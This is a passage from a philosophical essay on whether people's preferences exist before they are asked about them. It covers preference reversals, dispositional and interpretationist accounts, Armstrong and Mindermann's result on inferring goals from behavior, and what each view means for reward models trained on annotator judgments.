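| Choosing is accurate | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | −3, +1 | Air |
| Pricing is accurate | 3, 5 | +3, −1 | 0, 0 | Computer |
| The biases cancel | 4.5, 4.5 | +1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, +0.5 | Neither |

The first row becomes the second when $f$ is −3 for the air and +1 for the computer. A reward model trained on this person's choices would score the air higher. That ranking would be correct under the first row but not the second, and no further choices or prices could show which row is right.

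The answers can't determine the true values because the researcher has four numbers and six unknowns: two true values and four biases. A third method would supply two more numbers but introduce two more biases, so the researcher is always short by one number per option, however many methods there are. The answers do fix the difference between the biases. In every row, choosing adds 3 more to the air than pricing does, and 1 less to the computer. Even if all methods agreed on a ranking, they might share a bias, which $f$ can hide.

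One choice of $f$ deserves special attention. If $f$ is $-u$, the preference drops out of the equation and the "biases" are simply what people say under each method: 6 and 4 when choosing, 3 and 5 when pricing. That is the construction view. So a defender of prior preferences can always fit the answers, but so can someone who thinks there were none. (The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a related theorem about inferring goals from behavior.)

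Kahneman's comparison with fog fails here because nobody has an independent measurement of $u$ for cleaner air. Anyone can measure a distance, so psychologists can tell that people overestimate distances in fog. Delaney and colleagues assigned the value of each fruit themselves, so they could tell that their players underrated one.

### Assumptions that would settle it

A researcher can still recover $u$ by assuming something about the biases, and the assumption then needs support from somewhere other than the answers.

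If one method of measuring preferences has no bias, its answers are the preferences. One candidate, from Plott's hypothesis, is to observe the choices people make after practice with something at stake. Practice gives people a chance to notice their mistakes, which is a reason to trust these choices. In a 2015 email exchange with Sugden, Kahneman suggested another candidate, the answer that people themselves recognize as closer to their "true self". His example was a theatergoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. In informal trials, people who had refused to replace a lost ticket often switched to buying when they heard the lost-cash version next. Those who heard the cash version first said they would buy, and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. Kahneman concluded that people regard the cash version as the better guide to what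 they want.

Kahneman also reported that this doesn't always work. When people saw that they had answered differently about the same health programs, described once by lives saved and once by lives lost, they were dumbfounded and didn't feel that either answer was the real one. Asking people which of their answers is right is also an elicitation method. Sugden doubts that people's judgments about which answer is right stay the same across contexts. If they don't, this method is biased too.

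A second possibility is that the biases of the various methods average to zero, as in the third row of the table. Averaging works well for scattered errors, but Plott's hypothesis doesn't guarantee that errors are scattered. Tufano points out that it allows both symmetric errors, which leave the average bid in a market unchanged, and lopsided ones, such as sellers' habit of asking too much. The result also depends on which methods are averaged. Suppose the researcher adds a second pricing task and the person again values the air at 3 and the computer at 5. The averages become 4 for the air and about 4.7 for the computer, so a person who was indifferent now prefers the computer. Averaging therefore requires a reason to think that one particular set of methods is balanced, and reversal experiments don't provide one.

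The third option is to look for evidence outside the elicitation, above all at whether people are satisfied later. Delaney and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which people mispredict their own enjoyment, so their later experience of an option can correct what they said in advance. For some chatbot requests, such as code that has to run, the user soon finds out whether the answer was any good. But satisfaction covers only what people have tried, so the celeriac problem remains. It is also the wrong measure when a preference isn't about one's own experience. Someone may want cleaner air for the sake of people they will never meet, and be no happier for getting it.

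Bettman, Luce and Payne add in *Preference construction and preference stability* that construction can influence the experience itself as well as the prediction of it. If the way a shop describes a pillow affects how well its owner sleeps, the owner's later satisfaction is another observed value with its own bias, which the researcher has to assume is zero.

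## The view that preferences are dispositions to choose

People's answers alone can't show which part is preference and which part is bias. The dispositional view avoids this problem because it doesn't separate the two. It defines a preference as a tendency to choose or price options in a certain way. Someone who would choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer has two such tendencies, and had both before anyone asked.

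The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* explains that a vase standing safely on a desk is fragile because it is likely to shatter if someone drops it, even if nobody ever does. The vase doesn't need to be cracked already, and in the same way someone could be disposed to choose the air over a computer without ever having compared the two.

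### Why a preference is not just a choice

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson began to develop the theory of revealed preference, which encouraged many economists to treat preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. Guala's *Preferences* (2019) uses two diners to show why this view fails. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he eats at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent eats there because he likes it better. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed.

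Guala concludes that preferences are "belief-dependent dispositions". He defines a disposition by three elements: a trigger $C$, a behavior $B$, and a causal basis, which is whatever it is about the thing that makes $B$ follow $C$:

$$C\ [+\ \text{causal basis}] \rightarrow B$$

The brackets mean that we can know about the disposition without knowing its basis, as people knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists could explain why. Tony's disposition is to go to Vesuvio when he believes both restaurants are open. This disposition also covers situations that haven't come up, such as what he would do if Vesuvio charged five dollars more.

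One disposition can have different causal bases at different times. After food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times, first from a gut feeling, then because he remembers being ill, and finally out of habit. Guala says Tony has the same preference throughout. The basis doesn't even have to be psychological. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. A hiring committee can prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith only because its rules require majority votes on pairs of candidates.

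This part of the account matters most for constructed preferences. A disposition to choose the air could be based on Slovic's "master list" or on a habit of looking for noble reasons when choosing. The construction view's reasons for doubting that people have the list are therefore not reasons for doubting that they have the disposition.

Guala argues that behavioral economists already work this way. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Guala reads this as a more accurate description of people's dispositions, with a psychological explanation of how they arise. Contingent weighting and query theory could likewise be read as explaining why a person's dispositions differ between choosing and pricing.

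### What lies behind the disposition

In *Subjective Total Comparative Evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) argues that a human preference is a state of mind in which a person ranks options (comparative) as they understand them (subjective), in light of everything they consider relevant to the choice (total). If Jill ranks two jobs only by how much she would enjoy them, her ranking is partial. Her preference also reflects her moral commitments and anything else that matters to her.

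Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects this account and argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. As Hausman reports it, Angner objects partly because the account commits economists to saying that people weigh every consideration. Hausman replies that "total" only means "not partial", so a total ranking can still be careless, rest on a whim and collapse on reflection. Ranking everything completely and consistently would be superhuman, and economists who assume people do so are idealizing. Hausman's account therefore allows for rankings that people form hastily while answering a question.

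Johanna Thoma, another critic, identifies preferences with what people do or would choose. Hausman points out that a claim about what he would choose is a prediction. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, so to predict that he would choose the toast, Thoma has to assume he already has a disposition to choose it if he believed he had the choice. Hausman counts this disposition as a mental preference. He also accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, and limits his own account to humans.

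In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) recommends ascribing whatever preferences capture people's choices in the context of interest, and only then asking which mental states explain them. She expects these mental states usually to involve partial evaluations of particular features. This advice suits a developer who wants to describe how annotators choose between responses without a theory of what goes on in their heads.

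Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a stronger claim about the mind. They argue that scientists should accept as real whatever their best theories refer to, whether electrons or preferences. On their view, a state is a preference if it plays the role of directing a person's actions. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, objects that this makes preferences real by fiat, and that some respectable theories explain decisions by simple rules without mentioning preferences. This is a serious problem for the argument from best theories, but not for the view that preferences are dispositions, since someone who follows a simple rule is still disposed to choose one option over another.

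Dietrich and List also discuss a case in which dispositions to choose don't determine what the preference is. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one from a bowl of three, and takes the small one when the large one is gone. The guest may want a bigger apple but be following a rule of politeness, or may have a more complicated preference about apples in company. Both explanations predict the same choices, but Dietrich and List think there can be a fact about which is right, and that other evidence, such as what the guest says, could reveal it. So they treat dispositions to choose as evidence of a preference that may not be the whole of it.

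### Missing an answer that nobody has given yet

Suppose that on Monday an annotator has never seen responses A and B. If a developer showed the two side by side on Tuesday, the annotator would pick A with a probability of 80%. If the annotator instead rated each response separately, A would get the higher rating with a probability of only 30% (ignoring ties). The Bradley-Terry formula turns each probability into a gap between scores:

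| Method | Probability that A comes out ahead | Matching score gap, $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | 80% | +1.39 |
| Separate ratings | 30% | −0.85 |
| Equal mix of both | 55% | +0.20 |

A thing can have a disposition even if the probability that it shows it when triggered is only 80%. Petrol, for example, is flammable even if it is only highly likely to burn. Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that a thing can have a disposition and still might not show it when triggered.

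Suppose a reward model that a developer trained last month on other people's answers scores B above A by 0.85. Those scores exactly match how this annotator would rate A and B, but they miss how the annotator would choose between them. The model's average training loss on the annotator's choices would be 1.03, whereas scoring A above B by 1.39 would reduce it to 0.50. If the annotator picked B on Tuesday, the reward model would be right about that pick but still wrong about the disposition to choose. No single gap can match both dispositions, and a reward model trained on an equal mix of choices and ratings would learn a gap that matches neither.

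All of this is true on Monday, before the annotator has formed any view of A and B. The annotator may assemble an answer on the spot, but the tastes, memories and habits of attention that will go into it already exist, and there is already a fact about what the answer would probably be. A reward model can therefore miss a constructed preference before the annotator is asked. The construction view can also allow that a reward model mispredicts later answers. The dispositional view adds that the prediction is wrong about something true of the person now, so it rejects the premise that many preferences do not exist before elicitation.

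The view also explains how a reward model can fit every recorded answer and still be wrong. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) discusses an example of Thoma's in which someone drinks coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before important meetings. If researchers watch only on ordinary mornings, "always prefers coffee" fits everything they see but is false as a claim about the person's dispositions. Testing a reward model on held-back picks gathered under the same conditions would not reveal this kind of error.

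### Whether the question creates the disposition

One might object that the question itself creates the disposition. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* describes a sorcerer who makes a sturdy glass fragile at the moment someone strikes it. The glass would break if struck, but it isn't fragile before then. By the same reasoning, "she would pick A if asked" could be true of someone who has no disposition to pick A until the question creates one.

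The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair in the 1990s. In the version given by *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, a thing has a disposition only if it has some intrinsic property that would make it respond to the trigger, provided it kept the property. The sturdy glass has no such property until the sorcerer intervenes.

This gives us a test for elicitation. If a question makes people draw on reasons they already had, as in query theory, the basis for the disposition was already in place, and the disposition existed before the question. The basis may not have been in place if the questioner supplied the reasons. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, the experimenter showed some students how their answers could make them lose all their points, and they changed an answer. They may always have been open to that argument, but they weren't disposed to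 give the new answer until they heard it. Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions come and go, and that people can cause them to, as when annoyances make someone irascible. A long survey briefing could change a respondent's dispositions in the same way.

### Which triggering conditions count

"Prefers the air" is like "fragile" in that it doesn't specify a trigger, whereas "disposed to break when struck" does. If we specify the trigger for the preference, as in "disposed to pick the air in a side-by-side choice", the methods no longer conflict, but we also can't say which improvement the person prefers.

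Ryan Wasserman and David Manley, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), offer a way to keep the plain word "prefers". Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011) that they link a disposition to a "suitable proportion" of many precise conditionals. On their account, a vase is fragile if it would break in enough of the possible knocks and falls. Vetter argues that each conditional must describe its situation completely. On Wasserman and Manley's account, someone prefers the air if they would favor it in enough of the possible ways of being asked.

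The difficulty is deciding how to count. As with averaging across methods, adding more pricing tasks to the list can change the verdict.

The best reply is that the purpose determines which conditions count. We call both china cups and ancient manuscripts fragile, although we worry about different accidents in each case, and nobody concludes that fragility is unreal. Similarly, a developer who wants to know which of two drafts users will keep should care about how users choose between drafts. Depending on a purpose in this way doesn't make the answer arbitrary. But this reply doesn't help when people disagree about the purpose, or when they think some conditions are better than others for finding out what someone wants. The second case is central to the view that one way of asking has authority.

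### One preference or several

It seems natural to say that an annotator who is disposed to choose A but to rate B higher has two preferences. That seems to imply that there is no such thing as what the annotator prefers. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) suggest how a single stable feature of a person could produce both preferences.

In their theory, people rank options by the properties that are salient to them at the time. Let $M$ be the set of salient properties. Then a person ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ when

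$$\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \ \geq\ \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

where $\geq$ is the person's fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call a weighing relation. Take someone who cares about whether a cake is sweet and whether it is healthy, but more about health. With both properties in mind, this person prefers a healthy, unsweetened cake to a sweet, unhealthy one. With only sweetness in mind, the preference reverses. The weighing relation is the same throughout, and the person doesn't need to be aware of it. On its thinnest reading, it is itself a disposition.

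This fits Slovic's guess about why people choose the air but price the computer higher. It fits the traffic programs less easily. People saw deaths and costs in both tasks, so some further property, such as "saves the most lives", would have to become salient only when they choose. Dietrich and List acknowledge that people using the theory must say which contexts make which properties salient. Without limits on what they can say, or on the weighing relation, the theory could fit almost any pattern of answers.

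Even if the theory is right, the weighing relation ranks the healthy cake against the sweet one only once something determines which properties are salient. The relation explains why one person has two rankings, but there are still two rankings for a reward model to match or miss. It seems most accurate to say that the person has several preferences with a common source.

### A disposition to favor the option on the left

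An annotator might tend to pick whichever response appears on the left. This is a disposition to choose, but it would be odd to say that a reward model misses the annotator's preferences because its scores don't depend on where the responses appear on the screen. The view needs a way to exclude such dispositions.

Guala's account suggests looking at costs. He says that a cocaine habit falls outside the theory of choice if it is completely insensitive to price. An annotator who picks the left-hand response however bad it is would fail this test. But a mild bias passes it. Suppose being on the left is worth 0.6 points to the annotator:

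$$P(\text{left}) = \sigma(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + 0.6)$$

If the right-hand response is better by 3 points, the annotator picks the left one only about 8% of the time. A large enough difference in quality outweighs the bias, just as other considerations might outweigh a taste for pepperoni.

A better test is to swap the responses. If A is really worth 0.4 points more than B, the annotator picks A 73% of the time when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. Averaging the gap across the two positions cancels the effect of position and leaves 0.4. Averaging is safer here than it was for choosing and pricing, because there are only two positions and the developer can use each equally often. The test shows that the annotator's habit isn't a preference between the two texts, though the annotator may still prefer things on the left.

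A defender can also exclude the left-hand bias by requiring more than a tendency to choose. A passage on downes.ca (2024) describes desire as a set of dispositions in behavior, feeling and thought. Parents who want their daughter to do well in school help her, but they also feel glad when she succeeds and anxious when she doesn't try. An annotator with a left-hand bias probably wouldn't be disappointed to find a good response on the right. Hausman's account also excludes the bias if "total" means everything the person considers relevant, since few people consider position relevant. But Hausman also says that everything that influences choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through preferences, and that description doesn't exclude the bias.

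Under the richer requirement, a disposition to choose does not guarantee that there is a preference behind a constructed answer. Someone who would choose Program X over Program Y might feel nothing if the government adopted Y. Their disposition to choose X existed before the survey, and a reward model could predict it wrongly, but under this requirement it may be no more a preference than the habit of picking the left-hand response.

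## The view that preferences are the best interpretation of behavior

An annotator's habit of picking the left-hand response is a disposition to choose, and the dispositional view struggles to explain why it isn't also a preference. Interpretationists hold that a person prefers A to B if the best overall interpretation of their behavior includes that preference. If nothing else the annotator does suggests that they want good responses to be on the left, the best overall interpretation is that the habit is a slip.

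On this view, as on the dispositional view, the relevant behavior includes what a person would do as well as what they have done, so a preference can exist before anyone asks about it. It is hard to say what makes one interpretation better than another, and whether only one is best.

### Lewis, Davidson and Dennett

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The interpreter follows two main principles. The principle of charity is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that we would have in Karl's place. The rationalization principle is to ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter looks for something Karl wants and a belief that raising his arm will help him get it.

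Lewis and the philosopher Donald Davidson both turned to decision theory to make "good reasons" precise. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, trace its appeal to a theorem Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s about Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. According to the theorem, if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can deduce probabilities and utilities under which that person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. For an interpretationist, having certain beliefs and desires consists in fitting such a description, so an interpreter who finds the description can't be wrong about them.

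The theorem takes preferences as its input. Lewis said little about where the interpreter gets them, beyond suggesting "raw behaviour". In Davidson's more detailed plan, the interpreter watches which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means. Patterns in these choices reveal which word means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter can then work out which sentences the person believes, and give the sentences meanings that make as many of those beliefs true as possible.

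Daniel Dennett's version is less formal. To take what he calls the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict this way has beliefs in the full sense. *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is an internal matter of fact, like having a virus. On the other, it is like having style or talent, so whether someone has a belief depends partly on what we are interested in. Dennett's position is in between. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that we can detect only by using this strategy.

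Of the three, Lewis comes closest to holding that the best interpretation is unique. He accepted some indeterminacy where a person's attitudes are unclear, as with "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". If the principles of interpretation left more indeterminacy than that, he thought we must have overlooked some principles. Davidson thought there are many equally acceptable interpretations, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett judges an interpretation by how well it predicts behavior, and two different interpretations could predict it equally well.

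### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do what Lewis and Davidson wanted. Each one leaves the interpretation open, applies to no ordinary person, or requires information that the interpreter can't get.

Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation open. Suppose a woman called Karla is considering two pieces of news:

- X: it will snow in London and she will have a successful career
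- Y: it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career

Utility in this theory measures how welcome the news would be, and something already certain has a utility of 0. Here are two interpretations of Karla, with made-up numbers (each cell gives the probability first, then the utility):

| Interpretation | X | Y | Which does she think more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30, 1 | 0.25, 2 | X |
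| Second | 0.45, 0.67 | 0.50, 1 | Y |

Karla prefers Y to X under both interpretations, and the product of probability and utility is the same under both (0.3 for X and 0.5 for Y). The second interpretation comes from the first by this rule, with $c = 0.5$:

$$p'(X) = p(X)\,\big(1 + c\,u(X)\big), \qquad u'(X) = \frac{u(X)}{1 + c\,u(X)}$$

The rule preserves all of Karla's preferences, provided nothing she considers has a utility of −2 or lower. So the interpreter can't work out from her preferences which piece of news she thinks is more likely, although she may well have a definite opinion.

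Leonard Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities, but only for people with an implausible range of preferences. For every outcome, they must have preferences about an act that would bring it about whatever the world is like. Even a weaker version, which needs only two such acts, would require Karla to have preferences about an act that has the same outcome whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

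Other theorists start from richer information. Richard Bradley uses preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An observer can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but her choice wouldn't reveal how she ranks the two conditionals. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person is more confident of, which are among the facts the interpreter was trying to discover.

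This is a strong argument against Lewis's hope of deriving one correct set of attitudes from the physical facts. It is weaker against Davidson's more relaxed position, because Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that Karla has definite attitudes and set aside views on which interpreters partly create the attitudes they ascribe. It also concerns beliefs more than preferences, since the theorem takes preferences as given. The theorem needs a single ranking to start from, which constructed preferences may not provide. When choosing and pricing produce opposite rankings, an interpreter has to decide which answers were mistakes before using the theorem.

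### Splitting behavior into a reward and a planner

Lewis's principles may not settle which answers were mistakes. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the objection that any behavior would trivially confirm the principles, because an interpreter can find some desire that makes whatever Karl does reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result of this kind about AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behavior, and includes all the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy $\pi$ is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit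 the person if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI system already knows the person's whole policy, $\pi$. Even then, every reward function fits, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. This generalizes the problem of separating preference from bias in people's answers. It also matters in practice, because whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

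Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to favor the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Take a poker player, Alice, who can call or fold, and who calls:

| Account | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Planner |
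|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to call | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Alice wants to fold | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Alice wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Calls whatever the rewards are |

All three accounts can be extended to everything a person does. The first, for example, can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. Each account requires a description of the policy and a few extra symbols. Any pair that fits the person's behavior must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than these three.

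The second account uses a trick that works on any pair. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the sensible account of someone's behavior is that they want cleaner air and usually act reasonably. The trick gives another account, in which they hate clean air and reliably fail to get what they want. It predicts exactly the same behavior and is almost as simple.

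Simplicity may still favor the sensible account a little. If the reversal adds three bits to the program, and each extra bit halves an account's weight, the reversed account gets an eighth of the sensible account's weight. But more observations would never reduce that fraction, and the reversed account might be shorter in a different programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the simplest ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an anchor (an arbitrary number shown before a valuation) seems to affect prices for chocolate more than for wine. In an online exchange, a critic objected that an account can be complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behavior. If people act as they do because of what they want and how they pursue it, the shortest program for their behavior might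 consist of those two parts. Armstrong replied that the sensible account also has to identify which behaviors are biases, and that nobody has found a simple way to work this out from the policy. The critic seems right that the conjecture remains unproved, but the problem of the reversed account doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Looking inside the person can help. In the original version of the poker example, Alice has a strong hand and her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and believe from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior. We would still need to know that a variable called "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests, and nobody has labeled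 the variables in a human brain.

### The assumptions people use to interpret each other

People do often agree on how to interpret each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observed behavior alone.

Armstrong's *Three anchorings* illustrates the point with three reasons why someone might pay more for one box of chocolates than for another. The buyer may have just thought about a high number, the other vendor may have been very rude, or the first box may taste better. In each case, changing one detail changes the price the buyer will pay. Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, while people would probably disagree about the rude vendor.

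In *anchoring vs taste a model*, Armstrong tries to state the assumption behind these judgments. His example is an agent with one part that describes the situation and another that values things. The agent will pay £3 instead of £1 for a bar of chocolate if it has just seen a wheel land on £100 instead of £0.01, or if it learns that the bar contains nuts. The first part includes the nuts in the description it passes to the second, but not the wheel, which affects the valuation by another route. The assumption is that influences that go through the description reflect preferences, and those that take other routes are biases. A second agent could behave identically but include the wheel in its description and not the nuts. Under the same assumption, it would have a preference for high numbers and a bias toward nuts.

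Such an agent doesn't seem human, which is useful information. *humans interpreting humans* proposes using the fact that people have very similar models of one another. For example, they agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, likewise later called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because it would have been the right question only if Karl were a unique being.

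It is unclear how many assumptions an AI system would need to infer people's preferences. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples of biases and preferences are enough for the system to interpret psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases use much of the same machinery in the brain, and the system's categories fail outside the labeled examples. A smarter system would have the same problem, because interpreting a psychology paper as its author intended already requires some idea of what a preference is.

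A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone's preferences are the same in both cases, any difference between their actions and their approval must come from bias. This is attractive for reward models, which developers usually train on judgments about responses rather than on what users do afterwards. But the suggestion assumes that preferences don't change between acting and approving, which preference reversals give us reason to doubt.

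*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and works around it in practice by collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, then learning from these how behavior relates to rewards. This is sensible where such tasks exist. To apply it to cleaner air, a researcher would have to assume that people pursue clean air much as they pursue the goals in the training tasks.

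### How much a model of the planner recovers

Suppose we simply assume a planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) takes a standard one, under which people choose better actions more often, much as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Even with unlimited data, the observed behavior leaves open a whole family of rewards:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

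Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next situation. The factor $\beta$ sets how much the future counts, and $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the situation. The formula adds an amount when the person enters a situation and subtracts it, suitably discounted, when they leave.

When an annotator chooses between two responses and the task ends there, the formula adds the same amount to both, so their ranking and the gap between them stay the same. In this case the remaining interpretations differ only as Fahrenheit and Centigrade do. In longer tasks, the differences can matter more. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewards that fit the same observed behavior can predict different behavior once the environment changes. It also reports that some questions about changed circumstances have the same answer under every reward that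 fits, so a researcher can sometimes answer them without knowing which reward is right.

With weaker assumptions about the planner, an observer can infer less about a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do, and assumes only that their average shortfall from the best they could have done shrinks toward zero over time. An observer can then infer which action they most prefer in each situation, but in general nothing about how they rank the others. Given three chatbot responses, the observer could infer which one a person likes best, but not which of the other two they prefer.

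### Proxy failure without true values

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2021 series of posts called *Reducing Goodhart* that humans have no true objective $V$ of the kind that Goodhart's law assumes. To infer what someone values, one has to decide which physical system counts as the person, how to model it, what to do when it gives conflicting answers, and how to extend the results to new situations. Different decisions can lead to very different values, and Steiner holds that no one set of decisions is correct. For example, two observers can agree on all the facts about a reluctant addict and still disagree about whether the addict wants heroin.

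Steiner still thinks some ascriptions are better than others. He says a person has a "competent preference" for two bananas over one if treating them as wanting two predicts their actions well across many contexts without making the model of them much more complicated. The preference is incompetent if their answer depends on how someone asks or which arguments they hear first. By this test, many of the preferences that psychologists call constructed are incompetent. But competence measures how useful an ascription is for prediction, and someone may care deeply about a thing while being confused about it.

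Without a $V$, Steiner restates Goodhart's law as a claim about interpretations. Pushing the world to score extremely well under one reasonable model of a person's values tends to make it score badly under other reasonable models. For example, suppose there are ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate an unusual meal at 2 out of 10 and the last rates it at 1,000. Its average is about 102, so it beats a meal that all ten rate at 8. Averaging would make sense if one of the models were true and we didn't know which, but if none is true, Steiner thinks it is better to give more weight to the pessimistic models and avoid situations in which the models disagree sharply.

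A commenter objected that Steiner had shown only that a person's values are hard to infer, and that none of his points ruled out the existence of a good set of values that could be found. Steiner replied that he was criticizing the habit of assuming that people have a utility function and then judging an AI system against it. He considered it an open question how to describe misalignment without such a unique standard. The commenter found this confusing because Steiner seemed to call the framework wrong while arguing only that it was too hard to apply.

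The objection is a good one, because a hidden $V$ could exist and still be hard to infer, just as a ranking could exist beforehand and preferences could still reverse. Steiner's conclusion follows only if interpretationism is true, that is, if having a value is just being ascribed it by the best interpretations. These arguments rely on interpretationism without establishing it. Someone who accepts it has a good reason to drop the single $V$, because when several interpretations are equally good, no further fact makes one of them correct.

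### When a miss is determinate

An interpretationist who accepts several interpretations can still say that some reward models are wrong. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of acceptable interpretations of a person, and let $u_i$ be the values that interpretation $i$ ascribes. A reward model that scores A above B has definitely missed the person's preference if

$$u_i(B) > u_i(A) \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{I}$$

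If only some acceptable interpretations rank B higher, there is no fact about whether the reward model has missed.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model for a shopping assistant on the prices that people name for chocolate. The model scores a dull bar above a delicious one because the people who priced the dull bar had just seen a high number. It has missed their preference, since the number is a source of error under every acceptable interpretation of their behavior. If the model instead scores the dull bar higher because the delicious one came from a rude vendor, acceptable interpretations probably differ on whether the rudeness is a source of error, so there may be no answer to whether the model has missed a preference.

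This test doesn't require people to give the same ranking under every elicitation method. For the 41% who chose cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, one answer might fit the rest of their behavior better than the other. Someone who votes for clean-air laws and rarely replaces a computer probably prefers the air, whatever price they named. The best interpretation could also correct a bias that all the methods share.

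Whether a reward model missed what people wanted depends on which interpretations of their behavior count as acceptable. If the reversed accounts count, every ranking has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well, and no reward model ever definitely misses anything. A critic who says that a reward model missed something is therefore relying on normative assumptions. This is a minor concern in the case of the high number, where almost everyone shares the assumption, but a serious one in the case of the rude vendor, where a critic could reach either verdict by choosing assumptions that support it.

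Answering a question can also change which interpretation is best, because the answer becomes part of the behavior that needs interpreting. Suppose someone's behavior so far fits a preference for the air and a preference for the computer equally well. They then pick the air in a survey, defend the choice to friends, and start giving money to a clean-air campaign. The day before the survey, a reward model could have ranked the two either way without definitely missing a preference, but a year later it would be a mistake to rank the computer higher.

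## The view that one way of asking has authority over the others

When someone chooses cleaner air over a better computer but puts a higher price on the computer, an interpreter has to decide which answer, if either, was a mistake. On the privileged-method view, the interpreter should go by the answer people give when asked in the best way.

Since people may form their answers on the spot, defenders of this view need a reason to favor one method other than that it reveals what people already wanted.

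### Informed and unhurried choice

The most familiar candidate for the authoritative way of asking is to let people choose with the relevant facts and enough time to think. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her, so what she would want if she knew more seems a better guide to what would.

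*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives an example in which the case for information is even clearer. Energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can call this a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price and customers presumably want to pay less.

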